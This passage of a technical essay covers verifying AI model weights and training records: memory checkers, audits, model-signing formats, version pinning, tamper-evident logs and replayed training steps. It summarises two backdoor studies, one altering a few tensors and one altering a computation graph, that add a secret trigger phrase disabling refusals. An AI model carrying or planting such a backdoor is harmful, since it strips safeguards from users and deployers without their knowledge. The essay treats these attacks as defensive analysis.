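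Scanning everything is impractical for a large disk or database, so Clarke and colleagues also designed a hybrid. A hash tree covers all the data at rest. When a program starts work on some blocks, the checker verifies them against the tree and moves them to the offline scheme. At the end of the batch, it scans only the blocks under the offline scheme and can then return them to the tree. The tree also protects one bit per block that records which scheme covers the block. If an attacker flips the bit to make the checker use the wrong scheme, either the tree or the final comparison exposes the change.

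### Lower bounds on immediate checking

A better data structure can't remove much of the overhead of online checking. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for a database of n entries, an online checker must access at least on the order of log n / log log n storage locations per request. The proof assumes that the checker's own memory is much smaller than the database, and that the requested entry's position alone determines which locations the checker accesses. A conventional hash tree satisfies both conditions.

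*Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, 2024) removed the second condition, so the bound also covers checkers that choose locations at random or based on what they have just read. The paper also gave the first lower bound on the trade-off between reads and writes. If each read needs only a constant number of accesses, each write must need a very large number.

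For a disk with 2^28 blocks, log n is 28 and log n / log log n is a little under 6. Both figures leave out constant factors, but the gap suggests that a 28-level tree is not far from the best possible design.

Dwork and colleagues show how to reduce the number of accesses each read needs by increasing the number each write needs, or the reverse. For any chosen number d, they build a checker in which one kind of operation takes about log_d n accesses and the other about d times as many. With 2^28 blocks and d = 16, that is about 7 and 112 accesses, again without constant factors. Using fewer accesses for reads would suit a database that programs read constantly and seldom update.

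These bounds apply to the worst-case sequence of requests. A cache or a DMT can do much better when a program repeatedly accesses the same blocks. Arasu and colleagues accept that the worst case remains logarithmic and try to make it rare.

The bounds don't apply to offline checkers, because an offline checker doesn't have to catch a wrong value at once and so doesn't need proof with each read that the value is the latest. It accesses only the cell itself, and a final scan checks all the reads together. Over a batch of k operations on n cells, the scan adds n/k accesses per operation, which is at most one if k is at least n.

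The 1991 scheme is inefficient for short batches. For a batch of a million operations on a disk with 2^28 blocks, the checker would scan an average of 268 blocks per operation, nearly ten times the number of levels in a hash tree. Dwork and colleagues solved this problem with an offline checker that does a constant average amount of work per operation, whatever the batch length. The extra data it keeps in storage grows with the number of locations a batch uses rather than with the size of the database.

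### Concerto and FastVer

Concerto, a key-value store from 2017, applies offline checking to a database. It divides its work into epochs, and the check that closes one epoch also starts the next, so the store never has to restart with empty sets. Its multiset hash uses the AES cipher, for which modern processors have special instructions.

Concerto's best throughput was about 3 million operations a second, according to Arasu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Concerto. All its threads share one counter and one log of operations, which limits their combined speed. It also scans the whole database at the end of each epoch. With 10 million records, a client waited more than ten seconds for confirmation.

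FastVer removes both limits. It extends FASTER, an open-source key-value store, and runs a small verifier in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. Each verifier thread has its own counter and pair of hashes. If a thread receives a record with a later time than its counter, it moves the counter past that time. At the end of an epoch, the threads combine their hashes and make a single comparison.

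To avoid scanning the whole database, FastVer protects each record in one of three ways:

- It keeps the records in heaviest use inside the enclave, where they need no checking.
- It covers other frequently used records with offline checking.
- It leaves the rest to a hash tree, which is slow to check but adds nothing to the scan.

FastVer stores the nodes of the tree as records too, so it can protect them in the same three ways. Suppose a database has 2^27 records (about 134 million), and FastVer uses offline checking for all the tree nodes at level 20, of which there are about a million. To check a rarely used record, the verifier climbs about seven levels to one of these nodes instead of going up to the root. Different threads can work under different nodes at the same time. The final scan covers only the million nodes and the recently used records.

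The tests used a standard benchmark for key-value stores, with 8-byte keys and 8-byte values. In the main test, half the operations were reads and half were updates, with moderately skewed access. The hash-tree figure in the table comes from a separate test on one thread, so it is only roughly comparable with the figures for the other methods.

| Method | Records | Threads | Operations per second | Delay before confirmation |
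|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree with a cache | 64 million | 1 | about 100,000 | none |
| Concerto | 10 million | not given | about 3 million | over 10 seconds |
| FastVer, short delay | 128 million | 32 | 10 million | under 1 second |
| FastVer, highest throughput | 128 million | 32 | over 50 million | several seconds or more |

At the short delay, FastVer handled about 310,000 operations a second per thread, roughly three times as many as the hash tree. The rest of its hundredfold advantage comes from running 32 threads at once. This supports the argument that the hash tree's single root limits speed more than the hashing does.

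FASTER without integrity checks was less than twice as fast as FastVer when clients could wait tens of seconds for confirmation. It was up to ten times as fast with 128 million records and confirmation in under a second. Most of the tests ran on a machine without enclaves, with added pauses to imitate them. On a smaller machine with real enclaves, FastVer reached about 90% of the simulated speed.

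These results don't transfer directly to model weights. At 8 bytes per value, 50 million operations a second move only 400 MB of values per second. Offline checking also turns every read into a write, because the checker has to store a new timestamp whenever it fetches a record. Arasu and colleagues say this is why FastVer performs about the same on other mixes of reads and updates. If hundreds of servers load the same finished weights, each would have to update the timestamp on every block and coordinate its counter with the others. A fixed list of digests avoids this because the servers only read it.

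### What verify() guarantees

A FastVer client attaches a new, never-reused number to each request, so the store can't answer with an old reply. Clients also sign their writes, so the store can't invent any. When the store returns a record under offline checking, the verifier can't yet confirm that the value is correct, so it signs a provisional validation that assigns the operation to the current epoch. The verify() call later checks the epoch, and if the check passes, the verifier signs a second validation for the whole batch. The client needs both signatures before it can rely on the result.

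The guarantee is sequential consistency, which means that all confirmed results fit a single order of operations. This is slightly weaker than freshness, because the order must preserve the sequence of each client's own operations but doesn't have to match the real-time order of different clients' operations. If one client updates a record and then telephones another, the second could still read the old value without breaking the guarantee.

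The provider can also stop the service or favour one client over another. After a restart, the verifier needs one hash value kept where the provider can't change it, just as a verifier using a hash tree needs the latest root.

Arasu and colleagues used F*, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove that the core scheme's verify() detects any inconsistency unless an attacker finds a collision in the hash function. The code and proof took about 20,000 lines. Their tests used a separate verifier of about 500 lines of C++, which the guarantee covers only if those lines implement the scheme correctly.

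### The window of vulnerability

Burke and colleagues object that a program can act on a false value before anyone finds out. If an operating system reads a replayed permissions file and lets an intruder in, a failed check a few seconds later can't undo the intrusion.

Burke and colleagues measured the delay by adding batches to a DMT. The mean window of vulnerability was 800 milliseconds with 100,000 blocks in a batch and 8 seconds with a million. Smaller batches would shorten the window, but throughput improved meaningfully only with more than 100,000 blocks per batch. They also point out that FastVer uses batches of 4 million requests.

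This comparison overstates FastVer's delay. The figure of 4 million operations per thread comes from one small test on an array of records, and an operator can set a different batch size. FastVer also processes a batch much faster. Burke and colleagues' measurements work out to a mean delay of 8 microseconds per block in the batch, so the mean delay for a batch of 4 million would be 32 seconds. A single FastVer thread handled more than 10 million operations a second with offline checking, so it would process 4 million in under half a second. FastVer's longer delays arise when an operator chooses maximum throughput on a large database.

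Even so, half a second is long enough for a program to do something irreversible. The usual solution is to withhold results until the batch has passed. In 2002, Clarke and colleagues required the checker to complete its check before exporting any result that depends on unchecked data. Their example is a processor that runs a long computation for a remote customer and then certifies the answer. The customer needs to know only whether the memory behaved correctly throughout, so one check at the end is enough. FastVer applies the same rule to each request. A client that waits for both signatures never acts on a false value.

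Such a client has to wait for as long as the window of vulnerability lasts. The wait matters more when later requests need the results of earlier ones. A bank that processes a million unrelated payments can wait a second for all of them together. A program that follows a chain of ten records, where each gives the address of the next, would wait 8 seconds if every step took 800 milliseconds to confirm. An operating system follows chains like this whenever it opens a file. Burke and colleagues report that an immediate check takes about 2 microseconds when the cache is warm, so there is little reason to delay read checks on a disk.

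The program could instead follow the whole chain on unchecked data and hold back only what it sends to the outside world. Burke and colleagues suggested this variant for PAC. It works if the machine can intercept every output and discard everything the program has done since the last successful check. Whether late checks suit a training run, which computes for a long time before it releases a model, depends on the same condition.

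The customer has to discard the whole batch because a mismatch between the two hashes doesn't identify the false value. At 10 million operations a second, a FastVer batch that failed after one second would leave up to 10 million results in doubt. With a hash tree, the customer knows which block failed.

The provider can also make the window longer than it was in the tests by delaying the check. In FastVer, the untrusted store starts the check at the end of an epoch, but the guarantee doesn't force it to. A client that acts on provisional results therefore needs its own deadline, after which it treats a missing batch signature as a failed check. Without a deadline, a client that withholds results until the signature arrives is still safe but may wait forever.

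### Audits of data that nobody reads

Both online and offline checkers examine data when a program uses it or the checker scans it. A customer may also want to know whether a provider still has a checkpoint that no program has loaded for a year. Downloading the whole file would show this but take a long time.

Ateniese and colleagues proposed a more efficient audit in 2007, called provable data possession. Before uploading a file, the customer uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block, and stores the tags with the provider. For an audit, the customer picks some blocks at random, and the provider combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer. The provider can't compute the correct answer without the blocks. The customer checks the answer with the key and doesn't need a copy of the file.

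If a fraction f of the blocks is missing or altered, a random block is intact with probability 1 − f. The probability that a sample of c blocks includes at least one damaged block is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^c

With f = 1% and c = 460, this is 99%. The size of the file doesn't appear in the formula, so 460 blocks are enough whether the file is a gigabyte or a petabyte. If only 0.1% of the blocks are damaged, the customer needs about 4,600 blocks to reach 99%.

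The audit works well against a provider that has lost data in a disk failure or deletes it to save space, because such losses usually affect many blocks. An attacker who wants to change how a model behaves may need to alter only one tensor, one of the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fill about 372,000 blocks of 4 MiB. If the altered tensor fits in one block, a random sample of 460 blocks has about a 1 in 800 chance of including it. Reaching a 99% chance would take more than ten years of daily audits with new random blocks, or a single audit of 99% of the file.

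Juels and Kaliski's proofs of retrievability, also from 2007, add an error-correcting code to the file before the upload. The customer can then reconstruct the file if a few blocks are missing or wrong, and the random samples detect damage too extensive for the code to repair. This makes the archive more durable, but the customer has to decode the file before loading the weights.

Sampling also tests only what the provider can produce during the audit. A provider that keeps both the original tensor and an altered one can pass every audit with the original while sending the altered one to the server that loads the model. To catch this, the server has to check the data it receives.

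## The case for signing each finished model as a whole

Checking everything a server receives is easier when the data never changes. A hash tree on a working disk needs a new root after every write, and an offline checker must store a new time after every read. The files of a finished model need neither, so the publisher computes a digest for each file once, signs the list of digests, and uploads the files and the signed list to the storage provider. A server that loads the model checks the signature, recomputes the digests, and does not start if any differ. Current industry practice largely follows this approach.

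A digital signature suits a published model better than a MAC. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. Checking a MAC requires the same secret key that creates it, so any of a popular model's thousands of users who could check the MAC could also forge one.

The user protects the publisher's public key, or a record of the publisher's identity, instead of a root hash. This stays the same across releases, so users don't need a new value for each one, but they also can't tell from the check which release they are getting.

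### The OpenSSF format

The main format for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature file that accompanies the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged. It contains a manifest, which for a small model might look like this (with shortened digests):

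```
model-00001.safetensors    9f3a...c2
model-00002.safetensors    41c7...0e
tokenizer.json             e02b...95
config.json                77d1...4a
```

The signature covers the manifest, so the publisher signs a few kilobytes even if the weights fill a terabyte. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a demonstration in which a user signs a model with two billion parameters and then deletes its configuration file. The check fails even though the weights are still intact.

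Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a single manifest that ties the files together. With separate signatures, a provider could combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer (the table that converts text into numbers for the model), and every signature would still be valid. Because the manifest has a separate digest for each file, a server can hash several files at once and skip those it doesn't need. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a download site that offers the same weights in several file formats. Skipping files is safe only if the program that loads the model never opens a file it hasn't checked.

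OpenSSF plans to add other signed claims, such as test scores or a statement that one model is a compressed version of another. In the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the engineer Mihai Maruseac describes a proposal to put each claim on its own line of a single file. He points out that somebody could delete a line. A provider might remove a bad test result this way, and the remaining signatures would still pass.

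### Keys, identities and the public log

The format lets a company sign with an ordinary private key, a certificate from its own certificate authority, or a key on a hardware device. The company then has to guard its signing key for years, because a thief who copies it can sign anything in the company's name.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every training pipeline. Signing takes four steps:

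1. The training system logs in with a provider such as GitHub or Google and receives a token that states its identity.
2. It generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate linking the key to the identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The training system signs the manifest.
4. It records the signature and the certificate in a public log and receives a proof that the log contains the entry.

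The signature file includes the certificate and the proof. A user checks that the certificate names the expected identity and that the log contains the signature, which works even after the certificate has expired. The publisher has no old key to guard, but an attacker who takes over the login account can sign models until somebody notices.

If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry in the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, advises signers to watch the log for their own identity. The rogue model will still pass the check for any user who loads it before the company reacts, so the log, like deferred verification, lets the company detect the attack only afterwards. A developer that doesn't want to reveal its unreleased models in a public log can run a private copy of the service or use ordinary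 keys.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its download catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with OpenSSF to sign models during upload and check the signatures on its own servers.

OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype in which the site both confirms the uploader's identity and obtains the signature. This is convenient, but a dishonest site could sign an altered model in the uploader's name, and only an unexpected log entry would reveal it. CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change it before publication. A second signature at publication can then show that the release followed the approved process.

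Users of NVIDIA's catalogue have to run the check themselves, by downloading the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then running a command that compares them. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who saved the certificate earlier, or got it elsewhere, would detect the replacement.

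Few serving systems check signatures automatically. KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of machines, downloads files from object storage and starts the model without verifying them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a proposal to make KServe check digests and signatures first. The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared in July 2026. An existing add-on from Red Hat checks signatures, but only for workloads that an administrator has labelled. Maruseac said the same month that PyTorch and JAX, two common libraries for building and running models, might one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. For now, a signed model can go from NVIDIA's catalogue to a running server without anyone checking the signature.

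The check also has to fail when a signature is missing, because a provider that alters a model can delete the signature beside it. The KServe proposal therefore blocks the model from starting after any error, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. It also offers a mode that only warns, which helps operators prepare for the change but provides no protection.

### Approved bytes and approved signers

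An operator can instead pin a digest by writing the expected value into the server's configuration. The server then accepts only the exact bytes that match that digest, whereas a signature check accepts any bytes the chosen signer has ever approved.

Suppose a publisher releases version 1 of a model in March. In May it discovers that a certain kind of question makes the model reveal confidential documents, and in June it releases version 2, which fixes the problem. A bank switches to version 2, but its storage provider returns the version 1 files with the version 1 manifest and signature.

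The provider has returned the vulnerable version 1 unchanged, so the bank's server verifies the right company's signature on the manifest and every digest matches. The proof from the public log is also genuine, because the publisher did sign that version in March.

The server can reject it by also checking that the manifest has the right name and version. The name check blocks other models from the same company, such as a research prototype with fewer safeguards, and the version check blocks version 1 when the server expects version 2.

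| What the server requires | Altered file | Another model from the same signer | Older version of the right model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from the right signer | caught | missed | missed |
| The same, and the right name | caught | caught | missed |
| The same, and the right version | caught | caught | caught if the server knows the current version |
| Pinned digest | caught | caught | caught if the pin is up to date |

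Binding the version works only if the publisher included one, which the OpenSSF format doesn't require. The server also has to get the current version identifier from somewhere the provider can't change. The KServe proposal assumes that the server's configuration is trustworthy and lists freshness as an open question. Freshness is still a much smaller problem for a finished model than for a disk, because the operator updates one short value a few times a year instead of after every write.

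Software updates have the same problem. The Update Framework, a design that Sigstore uses to distribute its own keys, has the publisher regularly sign a short statement of which version is current. The statement expires, so an attacker can't keep presenting an old one for long. Model publishers could do the same, but they would have to keep signing for as long as anyone used the model.

Pinning gives the strictest check but requires a new digest for every release. Operators can combine the methods by checking the signature once, when they adopt a release, and then pinning the digest of its manifest on all their servers. They can deliberately return to version 1 by changing the pinned digest.

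CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is fair for altered files if users check the signature, but a distributor can still choose which signed version users get.

### Two tests of coverage

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on models with a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up as it processes text. The attack changes only the parameters that feed this memory into the rest of the model. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, these are six tensors that make up 0.019% of the total. The altered model behaved almost normally until a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. It then complied with 48% of the harmful requests in one standard test and 64% in another, compared with 0.9% and zero without the phrase.

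Fogel and colleagues also built a verifier that checks a signed manifest before the model loads. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. The rejection was expected, but one digest per file can show only which file changed, so the verifier presumably also compared individual tensors.

A random audit of 460 blocks would probably miss such a small change. Checking only the memory table would also have missed it, because the attack did not change the table.

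A signature is still valid if the model was already malicious when the publisher signed it. Signing the whole model also assumes that a finished model never changes, which may not hold for some models. Fogel and colleagues note that operators may store memory tables separately from the other weights, with looser access controls, and refresh them regularly. Each refresh needs a new manifest that also identifies the weights it belongs with, and the server again has to check which manifest is current.

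In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) changed a model's computation graph, the list of operations that a program applies to the trained weights, without changing the weights themselves. They added logic that disables the model's refusals when a secret phrase appears. The two models they tested, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, had refused every harmful request in the test. After the change, the attack succeeded on 62% and 70% of the requests, respectively, and responses took only 1.2% longer.

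A digest of the weights alone would not detect this change. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the full graph. Their claim that traditional model checksums don't work against the attack is true only of checksums that leave out the graph. The graph is part of the exported model file, so a manifest with a digest of the complete file would expose the change.

Converted models are harder to protect with signatures. Companies often download a model in one format and export it to another that runs faster on their hardware. They can't check the new file against the publisher's manifest, because every byte may differ. An attacker who changes the graph during or after the export therefore doesn't have to defeat the publisher's signature. The company has to check the original, convert it on a machine it trusts and sign the result itself. Schulz and colleagues also propose public registries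 of graph digests, which would help only when different companies' exports produce the same graph.

### The gap between the check and the use

A server may load different files from the ones it checked. In the KServe proposal, a small program downloads the files to a shared volume, checks them and exits before the model server opens them. In between, any other program with write access to the volume can change them. The proposal gives the model server read-only access, but this doesn't restrict other programs. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, it loads the files again without a new check.

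The proposal leaves this gap open because it assumes that the machine and everything running alongside the model are trustworthy. A customer who distrusts the cloud operator can't make that assumption. If the shared volume is a virtual disk that the operator controls, the operator can return the correct files to the checking program and altered ones to the model server. Maruseac describes users who check a model once after downloading it and then put it in storage that doesn't allow changes, which is safe only if they can trust whoever runs the storage.

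CoSAI recommends checking immediately before loading the model. This shortens the gap but doesn't close it if the server reads the files once to hash them and again to load them. The server can close it by reading each file into protected memory, then hashing and using that same copy. Some loading programs instead map the file, which lets the operating system fetch parts from disk as the model uses them, perhaps hours after the check.

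A fixed hash tree like dm-verity's suits such programs better, because it covers these late reads too. A finished model doesn't need a tree that can be updated, but it may still need a fixed one if the machine reads its weights from an untrusted disk more than once.

### How strong the signatures are

This protection depends on nobody being able to forge a signature. RSA, an older signature and encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys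 for 1024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

These results don't threaten typical model signatures. According to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), Sigstore by default uses ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, with the hash function SHA-256. ECDSA relies on a different mathematical problem, so a faster way to factor numbers doesn't break it. Sigstore also supports RSA, but only with keys of 2048 bits or more. NIST, the US standards agency, rates a 2048-bit key as taking about 2^32 (four billion) times as much work to break as a 1024-bit one.

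On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name an algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't say whether elliptic curves are affected, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the default model signature is among the weakened methods.

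According to the statement, NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. One of them, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions such as SHA-256, which suggests that the digests are still sound. If somebody broke ECDSA, an attacker could forge a publisher's signature on a manifest of altered files, but a server with a pinned digest would still reject those files.

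Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that both companies advise a faster move to post-quantum methods and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Trail of Bits, a security company, has changed Sigstore so that operators can choose among approved algorithms, and has written code for two post-quantum signature methods. Once the signing tools support such a method, moving an old model to it will take little computation, because the publisher only has to sign the manifest again, without rehashing the weights. Servers must then stop accepting the old method, or an attacker could still use it to forge signatures.

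## The case for verifying the training record as well as the stored files

A signed manifest does not prove how the publisher made the files. The developer may have trained on data it promised to leave out, or an employee may have added a hidden behaviour before anyone computed a digest. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also want a trustworthy record of the training.

In the designs described so far, an honest customer checks a suspect storage provider. Verifying the training record may instead mean that an outsider, such as a regulator or a buyer, checks the developer, who writes the record and has reasons to make it look good. A MAC does not help the outsider, because the developer has the key, and neither does a root hash that only the developer keeps. The outsider needs a copy of the root hash from before the developer had a reason to change the record.

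In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach worked out what such a log requires. They assume that an untrusted keeper builds and signs the whole log. Auditors store only short values and regularly demand proofs, and at least one auditor must be honest.

An honest developer can use the same kind of log to check its storage provider. A log with a digest for every save would list both of the K2 Team's checkpoints for step 84,250, and the later entry would identify the good one.

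### How a log resists rewriting

The simplest design is a hash chain. Each new value covers the previous value and the next entry:

c₁ = H(e₁), c₂ = H(c₁ | e₂), c₃ = H(c₂ | e₃), and so on

If the developer changes entry 2, every value from c₂ onwards changes. An auditor who received c₃ on Monday and c₇ on Friday can ask for entries 4 to 7 and hash forward from c₃. If the result is c₇, the developer has not changed the first three entries since Monday.

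With a hash chain, the auditor has to process every entry in between, which is slow for a long log. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving that one event is present in a log of 80 million might take an 800 MB extract from a hash chain, whereas their tree-based log needed 3 KB.

A tree-based log is a hash tree that grows to the right, and it supports two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and works like checking a single block in a hash tree. A consistency proof shows that the log keeper only added entries between an older version and a newer one.

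The example below has the same structure as one in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates. In this example, the log entries are steps of a training run. The developer gave the auditor the root R3 on Monday, when the log had three entries, and R7 on Friday, when it had seven.

```
Monday                         Friday

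     R3                                   R7
    /  \                          /               \
  h12   h3                    h1234               h567
  /  \                       /     \             /    \
h1    h2                  h12       h34       h56      h7
                         /  \      /  \      /  \
                        h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6
```

For the consistency proof, the developer sends h12, h3, h4 and h567. The auditor then makes these checks:

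1. H(h12 | h3) must equal R3.
2. H(h3 | h4) gives h34, and H(h12 | h34) gives h1234.
3. H(h1234 | h567) must equal R7.

The auditor used the same h12 and h3 to compute both roots, so the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the developer had changed the loss in entry 2 on Wednesday, Friday's tree would contain a different value in place of h12. The auditor's result would then fail to match R7 if the developer sent the old value, or R3 if it sent the new one.

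The auditor never sees an entry during this check. To disclose entry 4, the developer sends it with h3, h12 and h567. The other six entries stay private.

A consistency proof for n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests. For the 450,000 steps of the K2 Team's largest run, that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Adding an entry takes little computation because, as *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains, the root of a full subtree never changes again. In the example, h1234 is final once the fourth entry is added.

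A plain log of losses is small enough for an auditor to rehash in full in under a second, so a hash chain would suffice. A hash tree is more useful when a developer wants to reveal single entries or must answer many auditors.

With either design, the developer can rewrite every entry added since an outsider last received a root hash. A developer who invents the whole log the night before an audit can produce valid proofs for every entry. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever adds an event to send auditors the new root immediately.

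### Two histories from one log keeper

A developer could keep two logs, showing a regulator one that includes a failed safety test and customers one that leaves it out. Each log grows only by adding entries, so both pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log keeper can get around their audits this way, and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

The regulator and the customers can expose the deception by regularly comparing roots, a practice researchers call gossip. If they have different signed roots for the same number of entries, they can show anyone that the developer signed two contradictory statements. If their roots are for logs of different lengths, they can demand a consistency proof, which the developer can't produce.

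Gossip usually detects the conflict only after somebody has relied on a false log. It also fails if an attacker controls a victim's network connection and blocks the exchange. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes collecting signatures in advance. Independent parties, called witnesses, co-sign each new root, and users reject a root that has too few signatures.

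transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the rule that witnesses of this kind follow. A witness remembers the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. Suppose a log has 15 witnesses and users require ten signatures. Two conflicting histories would need 20 signatures between them. An honest witness signs only one of the two, so at least five witnesses would have to cheat by signing both.

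Syta and colleagues collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into one signature of roughly 100 bytes. That is fast enough for witnesses to co-sign a training run's root every few minutes.

Finding enough independent witnesses is harder. transparency.dev reports 15 devices in use, held by different custodians, but a single team operates the network. An earlier network from the same team covered Sigstore's log, among others. Messaging apps face the same problem with their public lists of users' keys. *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) reports that these apps rely on a small set of outside auditors to detect conflicting lists.

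The witnesses also don't examine the entries. They would co-sign a log of invented losses as readily as a genuine one.

### A record of every training step

Checking whether the entries are true means repeating some of the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that does this while the training runs. (Their "witness" is the signed record itself, not a party that co-signs it.) A separate program runs beside the developer's training code and handles each step as follows:

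1. It records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the training data.
2. The developer's code runs the step, and the program records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. The program derives a random number from the record so far and a secret. With a probability of 1%, this number selects the step for replay.
4. If so, the program restores the earlier state and runs the declared training procedure on the declared data. It compares the sketch of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the developer's results.
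5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one in a hash chain and discards the signing key. The next record gets a new key.

The developer has to commit to the result of a step before the random draw, so it can't cheat only on the steps that won't be replayed. The program also limits the size of the declared training procedure so that a developer can't hide training data inside the code.

The record includes a hash of every short run of tokens in the training data. An outsider can use these hashes to test whether a passage, such as a question from a public exam, was in the data. The hashes match only exact text, though, so a developer could train on a paraphrase of the exam without this test detecting it.

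### The sketch of the weights

The sketch has to be quick to compute because the program makes one at every step. The program multiplies each row of weights by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns than the row has numbers, then hashes the results.

Multiplying a row of two weights, 3 and 5, by a single-column matrix with entries 0.6 and 0.8 gives 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8. If the developer changes the first weight to 3.8, the product becomes 6.28 and the sketch exposes the change. To keep the product at 5.8, the developer must also change the second weight to 4.4.

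With l columns, the sketch reveals any change to l or fewer weights in the row. A developer who wants to leave the sketch intact must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights, which makes the change more likely to include the weight that a replay compares.

Anyone with the finished model can recompute the sketch and look for it in the record. This connects the released files to the training run. The system adds a full hash of each released checkpoint and a few randomly chosen weights.

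Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. At that rate, a 90-day run would take up to about 17 days longer. Kimi K3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, so the figures for a frontier model could be quite different.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem limits the chance that a dishonest record passes. If at least k steps broke the declared procedure, the probability that the verifier accepts the record is at most εᵏ. Leaving out a negligible term for broken cryptography,

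ε = 1 − p × g / n

Here p is the replay rate, n is the number of weights in the model, and g is the fewest weights a change must alter to escape detection by the sketch.

For ordinary cheating, the system does much better than this limit. Training on undeclared data normally changes the sketch or the optimizer state, so replaying the affected step exposes the cheating. Replaying 1% of steps catches a single bad step 1% of the time and at least one of 460 bad steps about 99% of the time, by the same formula as for random audits of stored blocks.

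Liu and Sharma's tests on altered training data closely matched these predictions, but they spread the alterations evenly over the run. A developer could put all the undeclared data into ten steps instead, and replay would then catch it less than 10% of the time.

The theorem gives a far weaker guarantee against a developer who crafts changes to escape the sketch. If g is 5,000 in the model with 2.02 billion parameters, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 1 in 40 million per step, and only 2.4% over a million bad steps. The real chance would be higher for a change that altered more weights. If it altered half of them, replay would have a 0.5% chance of catching it at each step.

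In practice, protection against hidden changes therefore depends on whether anyone can find a useful one. Liu and Sharma searched for weights that would change a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour on chosen text without affecting its other behaviour or the sketch. The sketch still flagged every altered model they plotted. This is encouraging, but they tried only one kind of search on a small model.

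### The program the developer must not forge

The theorem also assumes that the developer can't forge the program that signs the record. This is a strong assumption, because the program runs on the developer's own machine, where the developer controls the memory and storage. Anyone who extracted the program's secrets could sign a valid record for a training run that never happened.

The proofs allow for a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces mathematical evidence that a program ran correctly. To save time, the working system instead uses obfuscation, which scrambles the program to hide the keys inside. Part of the program also shares a Python interpreter with the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma call the protection there "best-effort".

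They gave the model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full security audit. The test is weak evidence that the software would stop a developer who has months to try and engineers who know the hardware.

The verifier must also allow only one attempt per run, by issuing a one-time number at the start and treating an abandoned run as a failure. Without this rule, a developer could repeat the training until no replay hit a bad step. Liu and Sharma write that this would take 100 full training runs on average at a 1% replay rate, which is right if each run has about 460 bad steps. With a single bad step, the developer escapes replay 99% of the time on the first attempt, so only the one-attempt rule stops it from trying again when a replay does hit that step.

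Real training runs may not fit the format easily, because each step must start from the weights that the previous step produced. The K2 Team returned to an older checkpoint 40 times, and each return would break the chain unless the format counted it as a declared step.

### Replay by outsiders

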